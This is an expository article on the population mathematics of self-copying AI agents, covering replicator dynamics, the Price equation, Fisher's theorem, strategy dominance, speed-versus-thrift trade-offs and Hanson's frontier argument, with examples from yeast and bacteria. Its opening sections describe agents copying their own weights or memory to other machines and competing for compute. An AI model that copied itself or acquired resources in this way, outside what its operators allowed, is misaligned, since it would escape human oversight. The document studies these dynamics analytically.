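# Selection among self-copying AI agents of differing efficiency

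## Self-copying agents, efficiency and the ways a type can lose

A self-copying AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own and can start new instances of itself. When many such agents draw on the same supply of computing power, they form a population, and the versions that turn computing power into copies fastest make up a growing share of it. Biologists have had a mathematical theory of such processes since the early twentieth century, and little in it depends on genes or cells. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that it would apply to AI systems too, and several 2026 papers develop models for software that learns, alters itself and designs its successors. Much of that work concerns what happens to the versions that copy themselves less efficiently. Some die out, while others survive in a niche that the more efficient copiers cannot enter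 or switch to a better way of copying.

### What a copying agent consists of

Most agents of this kind run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, a file that can contain many billions of numbers. Ordinary software around the model provides instructions for the agent's job, a memory with notes from earlier work, and tools for running commands or reaching other machines. All of it needs compute, meaning processor time on suitable chips.

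An agent that can access its own weight file can copy the file to another machine and run it there. An agent that rents its model from a company doesn't have access to the weights, but it can still copy its instructions and memory and start a second instance that uses the same rented model.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares the resources needed for copying a model's weights with those needed for more laborious ways of reproducing. Copying the weights takes no more than copying any other file of the same size. A model can instead write a program that trains a new model from scratch to write the same program, which requires a training run for every generation. Or a parent model can train a child on samples of the parent's text. Hintze tried this last method with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. After about two days on a rented high-end chip,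 the child's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks was roughly a third of its parent's.

None of these agents makes its own chips or electricity, but Hintze argues that they still copy themselves, because no known organism reproduces without outside resources either. A virus uses its host's entire machinery for reproduction, and a human needs a mate and a diet with the right amino acids.

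### Agent, strategy, type and lineage

An agent is one running instance. Its strategy is the way of acting that its copies inherit, such as a copying routine or a rule for dividing compute between copying and other work. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) separates an organism's strategy from the traits it ends up with. Investing heavily in armaments is a strategy, for example, but the size of the armaments also depends on circumstances. Similarly, two agents with the same strategy may leave different numbers of copies over the same period because one of them landed on a slow machine.

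A type is all the agents that share a strategy, and under the same conditions they have the same expected rate of copying. A lineage is one agent and all its descendants, whatever strategies those descendants use. Lo and Zhao (2026) rely on this distinction in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* when they follow an "adapted" and a "maladapted" lineage through a change of environment. The labels describe only how each lineage starts, since the maladapted one learns and improves in two of their three models.

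The share of a type or a lineage is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats types and lineages the same way, because descent from a given program is a property that an agent either has or lacks. Within one population, the share of agents that use a strategy can differ from the share descended from its first users.

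### The three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The agents must differ, copies must tend to resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more copies than others. Biologists name these conditions after the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Hendrycks calls heredity "retention", because imitating an earlier agent or modifying an existing design would satisfy the condition as well as literal copying would.

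The Price equation, a formula for how the population average of any trait changes over one generation, shows what each condition contributes. As Harris derives it, in words:

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change between parent and offspring

Relative fitness here means a variant's reproductive success divided by the population average. The covariance is zero if all agents are alike or if they differ but reproduce equally well. The second term covers heredity, weighting each parent by its number of offspring. If copies differ systematically from their parents, this term can cancel the gains from selection.

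Something can improve by selection without being a self-copier. Hintze gives the example of bus schedules, which planners often optimise with evolutionary algorithms. The schedules get better, but an outside program does all the copying.

A bit-for-bit copy of a weight file introduces no variation, and Hintze concludes that a model which reproduces only in this way cannot evolve. That is right about a single lineage starting from a single model. But if a population already contains two types, selection can still favour one over the other without producing anything new. The simplest of Lo and Zhao's models is an example, with two fixed behaviours and no mutation. The better behaviour spreads however rare it is at first, but it never appears if no individual has it at the start.

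### Fitness and efficiency

An agent's fitness is the expected number of surviving copies it leaves in a generation. Using the expected number averages out luck. Counting only surviving copies also matters, as one of Hintze's experiments with tiny self-copying models showed. Hintze chose the parents of each generation by replication speed alone. A mutant that had nearly stopped training its offspring replicated extremely fast, and in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out one generation later. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, which describes another model of copying networks, guards against this by defining fitness as a network's expected number of offspring multiplied by the probability that an offspring is a working network.

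When agents start and stop at different times, there are no distinct generations, so a type's fitness is measured by its growth rate. If each agent makes copies at rate b and shuts down at rate d, the type grows at rate r = b − d, and an agent leaves W = b/d copies over its lifetime. Smith and colleagues take b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, which gives two copies per lifetime and a growth rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Multiplying both rates by ten leaves W at 2 but makes the type grow ten times as fast, so two types with the same W can grow at very different rates.

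Efficiency is output per unit of resource, and the word means little until one says which output and which resource. Here the output is copies and the resource is compute. In Hintze's main population experiment every program received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. It spent part of that on its own training and paid one trillion for each offspring out of the rest:

number of offspring = (budget − cost of own training) / cost per offspring, rounded down

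The founding program used 15.6 trillion operations on itself and so produced 24 offspring. Only about one in eighteen was an exact copy, so it made far fewer exact copies per operation than total offspring.

More efficient agents are often fitter, but not always. An inefficient agent with a lot of compute may leave more copies than an efficient agent with little, and an efficient agent may use what it saves for something other than copying.

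### One population, four outcomes

Suppose that type A needs 10 units of compute to make a copy, type B needs 11, and the two are otherwise alike. Each generation, every agent receives 22 units, uses them all to make copies and then shuts down. An A leaves 2.2 copies on average and a B leaves 2.0.

The ratio of A's numbers to B's then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If B starts with half the population, it is down to 28% after 10 generations and below 1% after 50. B is undergoing share loss, meaning that its fraction of the population falls towards zero. Its numbers still double every generation, so a thousand B agents become about a million in ten generations.

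Whether B also goes extinct, with its numbers falling to zero, depends on the allowance.

| Compute per agent | Copies per A | Copies per B | B's share | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 units | 2.2 | 2.0 | falls towards zero | both types grow |
| 10.5 units | 1.05 | 0.95 | falls towards zero | A grows, B shrinks to nothing |
| 9 units | 0.9 | 0.82 | falls towards zero | both types shrink to nothing |

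B's share falls along the same path in all three rows, as long as there are enough agents to average out luck, because the ratio of the two fitnesses is 1.1 each time. Shares alone therefore cannot show which row a population is in. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) likewise say that studying extinction in bacteria and yeast requires absolute fitness, which predicts numbers, because relative fitness predicts only proportions. Many standard models in population genetics use relative fitness and set the population size independently of it. Smith and colleagues object that the population in these models never shrinks, however badly its members reproduce.

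If the total number of agents is capped, a type that keeps losing share goes extinct even when compute is plentiful. If the machines have room for only 1,000 agents and B starts with 500, B's expected number drops below one after 73 generations. In Harris's definitions, a trait "dies out" if its share tends to zero, so even a type whose numbers double every generation can die out in this sense.

Coexistence means that both types keep a positive share indefinitely. Suppose A's software runs only on newer chips, with room for 600 agents, and B's runs only on older ones, with room for 400. Each type fills its own machines, so B holds 40% of the population. B's less efficient copying doesn't reduce this share as long as each B can still replace itself. B therefore "prospers" in Harris's sense, which means that after some point its share never again drops below a fixed level above zero. His weaker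 condition, survival, also includes traits whose share repeatedly falls almost to zero and recovers.

The last outcome is conversion, in which a lineage survives by replacing its strategy with a better one. In the example of the shared machines, if every B agent adopts A's copying routine after 10 generations, type B disappears. But the descendants of the first B agents still make up 28% of the population, and selection no longer reduces that share because they now copy as efficiently as everyone else. If they had switched after 50 generations, they would have kept less than 1%. The B strategy is lost in both cases, but the share the descendants keep depends mainly on when they switch.

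### How software differs from organisms

The theory was developed for organisms, and software differs from them in ways that change its predictions. The most obvious difference is that software agents copy themselves almost exactly, so an efficient type keeps its whole advantage from copy to copy, while an inefficient type gets few chance mutations that might rescue it.

Reproduction is also fast. Hendrycks notes that AI systems could go through several generations in minutes. The fifty generations that reduce B to under 1% would take humans more than a thousand years, but they would take less than an hour for agents that copy themselves once a minute.

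Software can also inherit what its parent has learned. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who have warned about evolvable AI, count this among the main differences from biology. This inheritance gives a lineage with an inferior strategy a chance to improve before selection removes it.

Genetic mutations are small and random, and a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one, but an advanced AI might deliberately design a successor that, in Harris's view, has little in common with the original after a single generation. An agent's present fitness may then be a poor guide to how its descendants will fare.

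Finally, identical copies share the same flaws, so they fail together, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety of crop, a comparison Hendrycks also makes. In Lo and Zhao's model, every agent faces the same environment in a given generation, and a lineage whose members all make the same choice dies out the first time that choice is wrong. So a type can have the highest average rate of copying and still die out in one bad generation.

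## How fast a less efficient type loses its share

If both types have enough agents that luck has little effect, each grows at about its expected rate. We can then use the formula for exponential growth to calculate how fast the less efficient type loses its share.

### The replicator equation

Let nᵢ be the number of agents of type i and rᵢ the type's growth rate, which is its fitness in continuous time:

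dnᵢ/dt = rᵢ nᵢ

The type's share is xᵢ = nᵢ/N, where N is the total number of agents. That total grows at the mean rate of the population, r̄ = Σ xᵢrᵢ. A fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Under the replicator equation, a type's share grows at a relative rate equal to its fitness minus the population's mean fitness. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) derives the equation while allowing each type's growth rate to depend on the numbers of every type present.

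Growth rates affect the types' shares only through the differences between them. An operator who shuts down a random 2% of all agents every day lowers each type's growth rate by the same amount, so the shares change just as they would have without the shutdowns.

### Two types and a constant advantage

Suppose there are only two types, and A's growth rate exceeds B's by a constant s. If x is B's share, the mean growth rate is r_A − sx. B's rate lies s(1 − x) below that, which gives

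dx/dt = −s x(1 − x)

The solution is easiest to find from the numbers themselves. A's grow as e^(r_A t) and B's as e^(r_B t), so the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e^(st). From a starting share x₀, B's share is therefore

x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1 − x₀)e^(st))

The odds of B, x/(1 − x), are the number of B agents for each A agent. Their logarithm follows a straight line:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) − st

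B's percentage share falls along an S-shaped curve, fastest when B holds half the population. The log-odds of B's share fall by the same amount every day, whether B holds 99% of the population or 1%.

If A doubles every 10 days and B every 11, then s = ln 2/10 − ln 2/11 = ln 2/110, or about 0.0063 a day. The ratio of A to B doubles every 110 days and grows about tenfold in a year.

| Day | A agents per B agent | B's share | B agents in a population of 10,000 |
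|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 110 | 2 | 33% | 3,333 |
| 365 | 10 | 9.1% | 911 |
| 730 | 99 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,095 | 992 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 1,460 | 9,896 | 0.01% | 1 |

B needs about 730 days to fall from half the population to 1%. If resources are unlimited, its numbers still double about 66 times in that period, enough to turn one agent into roughly 10²⁰. No real supply of chips would allow that. In the last column, which is more realistic, operators hold the population at 10,000 by shutting down agents of both types at the same rate, which leaves s unchanged. B is down to a single agent after about 1,460 days. After that, the formula gives fractions of an agent, and when the last one is shut down depends on chance.

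The same curve, reversed, describes a newcomer's growth. If A starts as one agent among 10,000, it takes about four years to reach half the population. It stays below about 1% for the first two of those years, so an observer who tracks only percentages would notice little until late.

Laboratory biologists measure selection from the slope of this line. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* predicts the slope for mixed cultures, s, as the difference between the separate growth rates of two cell lines, assuming that the lines grow exponentially and don't interact. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* fits a line to the log ratio of two bacterial strains that compete inside fruit-fly cells. It uses discrete generations, and the ratio grows by a constant factor ω in each one, so the slope is ln ω.

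### Why "10% faster" is not enough

In the earlier example with separate generations, A left 1.1 times as many copies as B, and that ratio alone determined how the shares changed. With continuous growth, the ratio of growth rates here is also 1.1, but it doesn't determine how fast B's share falls. If A doubled every day and B every 1.1 days, the ratio would still be 1.1, but B's share would fall to 1% in 73 days instead of 730.

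Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises biologists for reporting this ratio as "relative fitness". Six of the nine articles he reviewed gave only ratios, so readers could not calculate s. Using the ratio to measure selection per generation also overstates its strength by a factor of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, for organisms that reproduce by splitting in two and rarely die. In the example, a ratio of 1.1 would imply that the log-odds fall by 0.1 in each of B's 11-day generations, but they fall by 0.069. So readers told that one AI agent copies itself 10% faster than another cannot calculate how quickly the slower one will decline unless they are also given a growth rate.

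### When the advantage changes

A growth advantage rarely stays constant for years. If it varies, the quantity to follow is the cumulative advantage, the total of s over time:

S(t) = ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du

The ratio of A to B at time t is its starting value times e^(S(t)). B's share therefore goes to zero only if S grows without limit. If S settles at a finite value, B keeps a positive share, given by the share formula with S in place of st.

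Suppose A's advantage starts at 0.0063 a day but halves every 110 days, perhaps because A suits a kind of chip that operators are gradually replacing. The cumulative advantage then approaches 1. Although A always copies faster, B's share, starting from one half, levels off at 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

If the advantage fades more slowly, B eventually loses its whole share. For example, the advantage might fall to half its initial value after 110 days, a third after 220 and a quarter after 330. Although it shrinks towards zero, its total over time grows without limit. The test gives only B's eventual share, not the time taken to reach it. In this example, B takes about 228 years to fall to 1%, compared with two years under a constant advantage.

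The advantage can also change sign. If S keeps reaching higher peaks and then coming back down, B's share falls lower each time and then recovers. In a real population, B may well die out at one of those low points, because the number of agents must be a whole number.

Chevin simulated two genotypes that grow at different speeds but have the same carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops. The faster-growing genotype's advantage shrinks toward zero as the population approaches that size. Chevin recommends growing the genotypes separately as well as together, to distinguish this kind of change from one that depends on the genotypes' shares of the population.

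Some experiments report the cumulative advantage directly. The competition assays in *Using TraDIS as a complementary approach to long term evolution* lasted one, three or five days, and the biologists subtracted one *E. coli* strain's total logarithmic growth from the other's without dividing by the number of days. This shows which strain won, but totals from assays of different lengths can't be used to compare how fast one strain outgrew the other.

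### The Price equation

With hundreds of types, it is often easier to follow an average, such as the average compute an agent needs to make a copy, than each type's share. The Price equation describes how such an average changes, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the equation is just the product rule of calculus applied to finite steps.

Let wⱼ be the number of copies that an agent of type j leaves, and w̄ the population average. Let zⱼ be the type's trait value, and zⱼ′ the average value among its copies. In the next generation, the fraction descended from type j is xⱼ′ = xⱼwⱼ/w̄. The average trait goes from Σ xⱼzⱼ to Σ xⱼ′zⱼ′. Subtract the old average from the new one, then add and subtract Σ xⱼ′zⱼ:

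Δz̄ = Σ (xⱼ′ − xⱼ)zⱼ + Σ xⱼ′(zⱼ′ − zⱼ)

The first sum is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, because xⱼ′ − xⱼ = xⱼ(wⱼ/w̄ − 1) and relative fitness averages one. The second sum is the average change in the trait from parent to copy.

In the earlier population, A needs 10 units of compute per copy and leaves 2.2 copies, while B needs 11 units and leaves 2.0. At equal shares the covariance is about −0.024, so one generation of selection lowers the average compute needed per copy from 10.5 units to 10.476. If copies needed an average of 0.024 units more than their parents, that increase would cancel the reduction.

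The equation is an identity, so it holds for any pattern of fitness and inheritance but predicts very little. Calculating the next generation's average requires already knowing how many copies each type will leave and how those copies will differ from their parents. Looking two generations ahead also requires the new covariance, which the equation doesn't supply. *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) accordingly treats it as a way to separate the effect of selection from that of the environment. The average also doesn't determine the population's make-up. If agents need 10.5 units on average, the population could be an even mix of A and B, or every agent could need 10.5.

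### Fisher's theorem

Fitness is itself a trait, so it can take the place of z. The covariance of relative fitness with fitness is the variance of fitness divided by its mean:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + Σ xⱼ′(wⱼ′ − wⱼ)

Here wⱼ′ is the average fitness of the copies that type j leaves. Harris drops the second sum by assuming perfect copying and a fixed fitness for each type. This leaves a discrete version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness keeps rising until every remaining agent is equally fit. In the example, it rises from 2.1 copies to about 2.105 in one generation.

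In continuous time, selection raises the mean growth rate at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates. For two types, this variance is s²x(1 − x). The mean rises fastest when A and B are equally common and slows toward zero as B disappears, because less variation remains for selection to act on.

The second sum contains everything Fisher's theorem leaves out, including copying errors and any change in a type's own fitness, for instance when a rival arrives or compute runs short. Baez notes that the corresponding term in continuous time vanishes only in special cases, such as constant fitness. The second sum can also cancel the gain completely. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), this happens whenever fitness means relative fitness. Average relative fitness is one in every generation, so the second sum must equal minus the variance. The same happens in the fixed population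 of 10,000 agents. Its average growth rate is zero on the first day and still zero four years later, even though A has replaced nearly every B by then. Each type's growth rate falls as A spreads, because its competitors are better copiers on average.

Biologists argued for decades over what Fisher had meant. Many read him as claiming that the average fitness of a population always increases, which is false in general. George Price, and later Warren Ewens, concluded that he had meant only the part of the change that the variance accounts for, and Ewens thought the theorem much less important on that reading. Frank defends Fisher's aim, which was to isolate selection from everything else that happens in evolution. Fisher himself insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. His method holds each gene's average effect on fitness constant and calculates how the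 change in gene frequencies alone would alter mean fitness. This is a reasonable way to assign causes, but forecasting whether a population of agents will get better at copying requires the whole change, including the part Fisher set aside.

Baez proves a related result that needs no such omission. Under the replicator equation,

Σ (dxᵢ/dt)²/xᵢ = Var(r)

The left side measures how fast the population's make-up is changing. So differences in growth rate always shift the shares, whether or not the average agent becomes fitter.

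### When a strategy is always worse

If an agent's fitness depends on what the others are doing, the advantage changes as the shares change, and calculating the total advantage over time requires knowing the population's entire path. Game theory avoids this calculation when a strategy is strictly dominated, meaning that some alternative has higher fitness whatever the rest of the population does. Under the replicator equation, the share of every strictly dominated strategy goes to zero. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits Akin with the original 1980 result and gives a short proof.

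The proof amounts to the cumulative-advantage test. Fitness varies continuously with the population's state, and the possible states form a closed and bounded set, so the fitness gap between the better strategy and the worse one has a smallest value ε, which is above zero. The cumulative advantage after time t is at least εt, so it grows without limit. The worse strategy's share shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt), the exponential rate that *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) also gives for the standard replicator equation. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a variant that groups strategies into classes.

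A type can also lose its share to a mixture of strategies. Suppose a code specialist grows by 4% a day when customers mostly want code and doesn't grow when they mostly want text. A text specialist does the opposite, and a generalist always grows by 1.9% a day. If demand alternates evenly, each specialist grows more slowly than the generalist half the time. But the two specialists' growth rates average 2% under any pattern of demand, so the average of their log shares gains 0.1% a day on the generalist's log share. That average can't rise above zero, because no share can exceed one, so the generalist's log share must fall without limit and its share must approach zero.

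The theorem depends on several assumptions, and some of them are easy to violate:

- Every strategy in question must be present at the start, as *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* specifies.
- The dominance must be strict. If A outgrows B only in the presence of a third type that is itself dying out, the gap may close quickly enough for B to keep a positive share.
- The payoffs must measure fitness. A strategy that earns more money or compute in every situation wins only if the earnings turn into copies. Even then, diminishing returns can save a strategy that only a mixture dominates.
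- For dominance by a mixture, time must be continuous. Let each specialist leave three copies per agent in a good generation and one in a bad generation, while the generalist always leaves 1.9. If good and bad alternate, a specialist multiplies by 3 over two generations and the generalist by 3.61. The generalist takes over, although the specialists' average is higher in every generation.

Dekel and Scotchmer discovered the last problem in 1992. According to Viossat, it arises because log shares in discrete time change by the logarithm of the number of copies, and variation in that number lowers the average logarithm. The problem doesn't arise when a single strategy dominates another, because the dominant strategy always makes more copies and so always has the higher logarithm.

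*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) gives an extreme example of payoffs that don't measure fitness. Its model keeps the replicator equation but weights each payoff by the logarithm of the probability of the opponent's action instead of the probability itself. These logarithms are negative, so higher payoffs lower a strategy's score and the dominant strategy disappears. The model describes an agent evaluating its own plans, so it doesn't predict what happens in populations of copiers. The theorem still holds if dominance is defined by fitness instead of payoff.

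Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also list known exceptions that don't need an unusual fitness formula. Dominated strategies can persist if agents switch strategies by imitation rules that favour rare ones. Random shocks can even eliminate the dominant strategy. Imhof showed this in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating. Defectors die out if their payoffs are sufficiently noisier than the cooperators'.

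### Vallier's strategic replicators

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025, preprint) applies these ideas to AI lineages that manage a budget and decide how many copies of themselves to run. In the model, a lineage's fitness is its return on compute, or what it earns per unit of shared capacity it uses. One theorem is that a type disappears if some mixture of other types has higher fitness throughout a region that the population never leaves.

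The conclusion is correct under the replicator equation, but the theorem's statement omits two necessary conditions. All the types in the dominating mixture must be present at the start, and the region must be closed, or else the smallest fitness gap could be zero. The proof is also flawed. It uses the same log ratio as Viossat's, then relies on an earlier theorem to show that the dominating mixture doesn't vanish. That theorem assumes that feedback from the population's make-up on fitness offsets less than a fixed fraction of the gain from variance, so that mean fitness always rises, but the elimination theorem doesn't assume this. Parts of the mixture can also vanish. For example, if demand for code never lets up, the text specialist dies out along with the generalist. The step is unnecessary because, as Viossat observed, a log share can't exceed zero.

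Vallier mainly adds a claim about which types can remain. He plots each agent type by its return and its capacity use per unit of cost, and calls the upper edge of the plot, including mixtures of types, the frontier. He concludes that any stable population contains only types on the frontier. In his example, a generalist returns 1.2 and uses 0.9 units of capacity per unit of cost. Splitting the money equally between "planners" and simple "executors" uses the same capacity but returns 1.3, so the generalist should disappear. This follows from the elimination theorem only if the generalist is at a disadvantage for every make-up of the population, but the plot uses fixed returns and costs.

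Types on the frontier can also die out. Vallier's planners return 1.6 per unit of cost and 2 per unit of capacity, while his executors return 1 per unit of each. The executors are on the frontier and the generalist isn't. But if each type were a separate lineage that grew at a rate equal to its return, the executors would lose share to the generalist, and the planners would displace both.

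## What selection rewards: speed, thrift and spending on other goals

Vallier's executors lose ground because selection compares growth rates, and efficiency is only one of the things that determine a type's growth rate.

### Four parts of the growth rate

Let a be the amount of compute an agent acquires per hour, and y its yield, the number of copies it makes from each unit of compute. Let c be the fraction of its compute that it spends on anything other than copying, and d the rate at which agents of its type shut down. Then the type's growth rate is

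r = a y (1 − c) − d

The copying rate is b = a y (1 − c), in which only the yield, y, measures efficiency. A type that doubles its yield copies itself no faster if it also acquires compute half as fast.

Reducing shutdowns matters more, relative to increasing yield, for types that copy slowly. If b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, halving the shutdown rate raises r by 0.05, as much as a 25% increase in yield would. If b = 2 and d is still 0.1, a 2.5% increase in yield raises r by the same amount.

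The four quantities also affect one another. Copying faster may lower the yield, for example, and compute spent on other things may bring in more compute.

### Speed against thrift

Suppose one type of agent copies itself at a rate of 1.0 an hour and uses 4 units of compute per copy. A thriftier type copies itself at a rate of 0.8 an hour but uses only 1 unit per copy. No agent shuts down, and both types copy at full speed until the compute runs out.

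If one agent of each type starts on a shared pool of 1,000 units, the pool runs out at the time T that solves

4(e^T − 1) + (e^(0.8T) − 1) = 1,000

The first term is the compute the wasteful type has used by then, and the second is the compute the thrifty type has used. The solution is about 5.4 hours.

| | Wasteful type | Thrifty type |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per agent per hour | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Compute per copy | 4 units | 1 unit |
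| Compute acquired per agent per hour | 4 units | 0.8 units |
| Final number, shared pool of 1,000 units | 232 | 78 |
| Final number, separate pools of 500 units | 126 | 501 |

In the shared pool, the wasteful type uses 92% of the compute, including most of what the thrifty type would have needed later. With a pool of its own, the thrifty type takes nearly eight hours to use up its 500 units, compared with about five for the wasteful type, but it loses nothing by being slower.

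The number of agents that share a pool also matters. Suppose 100 agents share 50,000 units, still 500 each. If all are thrifty, each lineage grows to 501 agents, counting the original. If one copies wastefully instead, its lineage reaches about 1,940 while each of the others reaches about 430. If all 100 are wasteful, each lineage reaches only 126, but if one of them were thrifty instead, its lineage would reach only 48. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent does better by being wasteful whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all are wasteful than if all are thrifty.

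With only two agents per pool, the wasteful one uses up much of its own future supply. Two thrifty agents on 1,000 units reach 501 each, but if one switches to wasteful copying, it reaches only 232. It still outnumbers its partner three to one, so the wasteful type gains share within every mixed pool. But pools with two thrifty agents produce far more agents in total. If agents from all the pools then pair up at random on fresh pools, the thrifty type gains share overall whenever it starts with more than about 15% of the population. Below that, too few thrifty agents have thrifty partners, and the wasteful type takes over.

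### The trade-off in yeast and bacteria

The example follows a result from biology. Cells store energy from food in a molecule called ATP, which they can often make either quickly or efficiently. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, argued that the faster, more wasteful cells may win when cells compete for a shared food supply. In a simple version of their model, one unit of food makes ten thrifty cells or one wasteful cell. The thrifty cells grow alone at first, and the simulation then adds a very small number of wasteful cells to test whether they can spread.

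The biologists described slow, economical ATP production as a form of cooperation, which may evolve if cells stay close to where they were born. The food a thrifty cell leaves behind is then more likely to feed its relatives, much as compute in a separate pool goes only to a thrifty agent's own copies. But neighbouring relatives also compete with each other, so staying together doesn't always favour thrift.

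Yeast is the best-known case. Some yeasts ferment sugar even when they have enough oxygen to respire, which is called the Crabtree effect. Fermentation yields 2 ATP per molecule of glucose, compared with about 18 from respiration. Pfeiffer and Morley (2014) reviewed the competing explanations in *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* and concluded that faster ATP production was probably the main reason the effect evolved, although biologists still disagree about its advantages.

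Fermentation looks less wasteful if protein, rather than sugar, is the scarce resource. A cell can devote only part of its protein to the enzymes that release energy, and Nilsson and Nielsen (2016) calculated in *Metabolic Trade-offs in Yeast are Caused by F1F0-ATP synthase* that fermentation makes more ATP per unit of protein mass than respiration does. So a yeast cell that wastes sugar may be using its enzymes efficiently. Similarly, an AI agent that wastes electricity may use scarce chips efficiently, and selection is more likely to favour it if chips, rather than electricity, limit its copying.

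Laboratory evolution also gives some support to the trade-off. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* cites two studies in which yeast evolved for a long time in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients. The evolved strains grew faster but produced less biomass from their food. However, *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that the trade-off has not appeared in every experiment.

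The physical reason for the trade-off helps explain the exceptions. *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* explains that a reaction that captured all the available energy as ATP would have none left to drive it forward, so its rate would be zero. This rules out perfect yield at high speed, but a cell far from that limit may be able to improve both. The same should be true of software. Running a processor faster usually requires more energy per operation, so an agent with well-written code may have to choose between speed and thrift. An agent whose code repeats a calculation can improve both by removing the repetition.

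Types with the same growth rate can differ in yield. *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism* describes one trade-off between growth rate and the highest possible yield, and another between sugar uptake and yield at a fixed growth rate. The second follows from the formula for r, because if a × y stays the same, a type with half the yield must acquire resources twice as fast. If two such types draw on the same pool, neither gains share, but the one with the lower yield leaves fewer resources for both.

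### The cost of spending on other goals

Suppose now that two types acquire compute at the same rate and have the same yield, but one spends a fraction c of its compute on goals other than copying. It might run experiments, play chess or look after people who can't pay. Its rival spends everything on copying. If the rival copies at rate b and both types have the same shutdown rate, the rival's growth advantage is

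s = c b

If c is 1% and the rival doubles every 10 days with no shutdowns, s is about 0.0007 a day. By the share formula, the spender then takes about 18 years to fall from half the population to 1%. The time is inversely proportional to c:

| Fraction spent on other goals | Rival's doublings before the spender falls from 50% to 1% | Time at one doubling per 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 1.8 years |
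| 1% | 663 | 18 years |
| 0.1% | 6,629 | about 180 years |

No real population could double 663 times. If the rival grew from one agent to a billion, which takes 30 doublings, a 1% spender that started with equal numbers would still make up about 45% of the population. Even after 266 doublings, enough to turn one agent into about as many agents as there are atoms in the observable universe, the spender would make up about 14%. A single expansion therefore gives the rival only a limited advantage over an agent that spends 1% on other things.

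Most of the loss has to come after growth stops. In a full population, agents still shut down and new copies replace them. If the types compete for each vacancy in proportion to their copying rates, a 1% spender falls from half the population to 1% in about 13 years when the average agent runs for 10 days, and in about 460 years when the average agent runs for a year. If agents never have to give up their machines, the spender's share stays the same.

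These figures also assume that the spending brings nothing back. An agent that spends 1% of its compute on other work breaks even if this raises the compute it acquires by slightly more than 1%. For example, customers might reward it for useful work, or other agents might share information with one that helps them. If the return is above break-even, selection favours the spending, up to the point where any more would bring back less compute than it uses.

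### The argument that selection removes such agents

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gave an influential version of the argument that spending on other goals eventually disappears. It concerns space colonists, who might be machines, but most of the reasoning would apply to any self-copiers that compete for unclaimed resources. Together with his later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), it relies on six premises:

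1. Colonists differ in what they value, or come to differ over time.
2. Colonies tend to inherit the values of the colonists who founded them.
3. Each colony is free to act on its values, and no central authority prevents it from expanding.
4. Unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first.
5. Those who fall behind can't catch up through better technology or greater wealth. Everyone has much the same technology, it has almost stopped improving, and nothing can travel faster than light.
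6. The race lasts for many generations.

The first two premises provide the variation and heredity that selection needs. The others ensure that colonists who expand faster leave more descendants and that this difference has time to accumulate. So the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those who expand at the highest speed they can sustain, and any who divert resources to comfort, art or the welfare of others will have fallen behind.

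Hanson derives the frontier speed from a simple condition. A colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches N seeds towards new ones. If A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, each colony founds on average

G = N/A

new colonies. Suppose G were greater than one at the frontier. Some colonists could then launch their seeds a little earlier or send them a little farther. They would found fewer colonies but still replace themselves, and their descendants would pull ahead. This remains possible until G falls to one, so the stable frontier moves at the highest speed at which each colony just replaces itself. A colony that spends part of its resources on luxuries launches fewer seeds. At the same speed it would have G below one and die out, so it has to slow down.

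Selection at the frontier thus turns all surplus growth into speed. A colony might launch a trillion seeds of which one survives. In Hanson's model, a million seeds that are twice as good at withstanding the journey would be worth just as much, and so would a thousand seeds that are twice as good again. The colonists use up their resources at each stop to reach the next sooner, like the wasteful agents in the shared pool. In the later essay, Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks.

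The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution. He feared that activities such as art, humour and play could disappear among future minds if those activities no longer helped anyone compete. His conclusion, like Hanson's, depends on competition continuing without a central authority.

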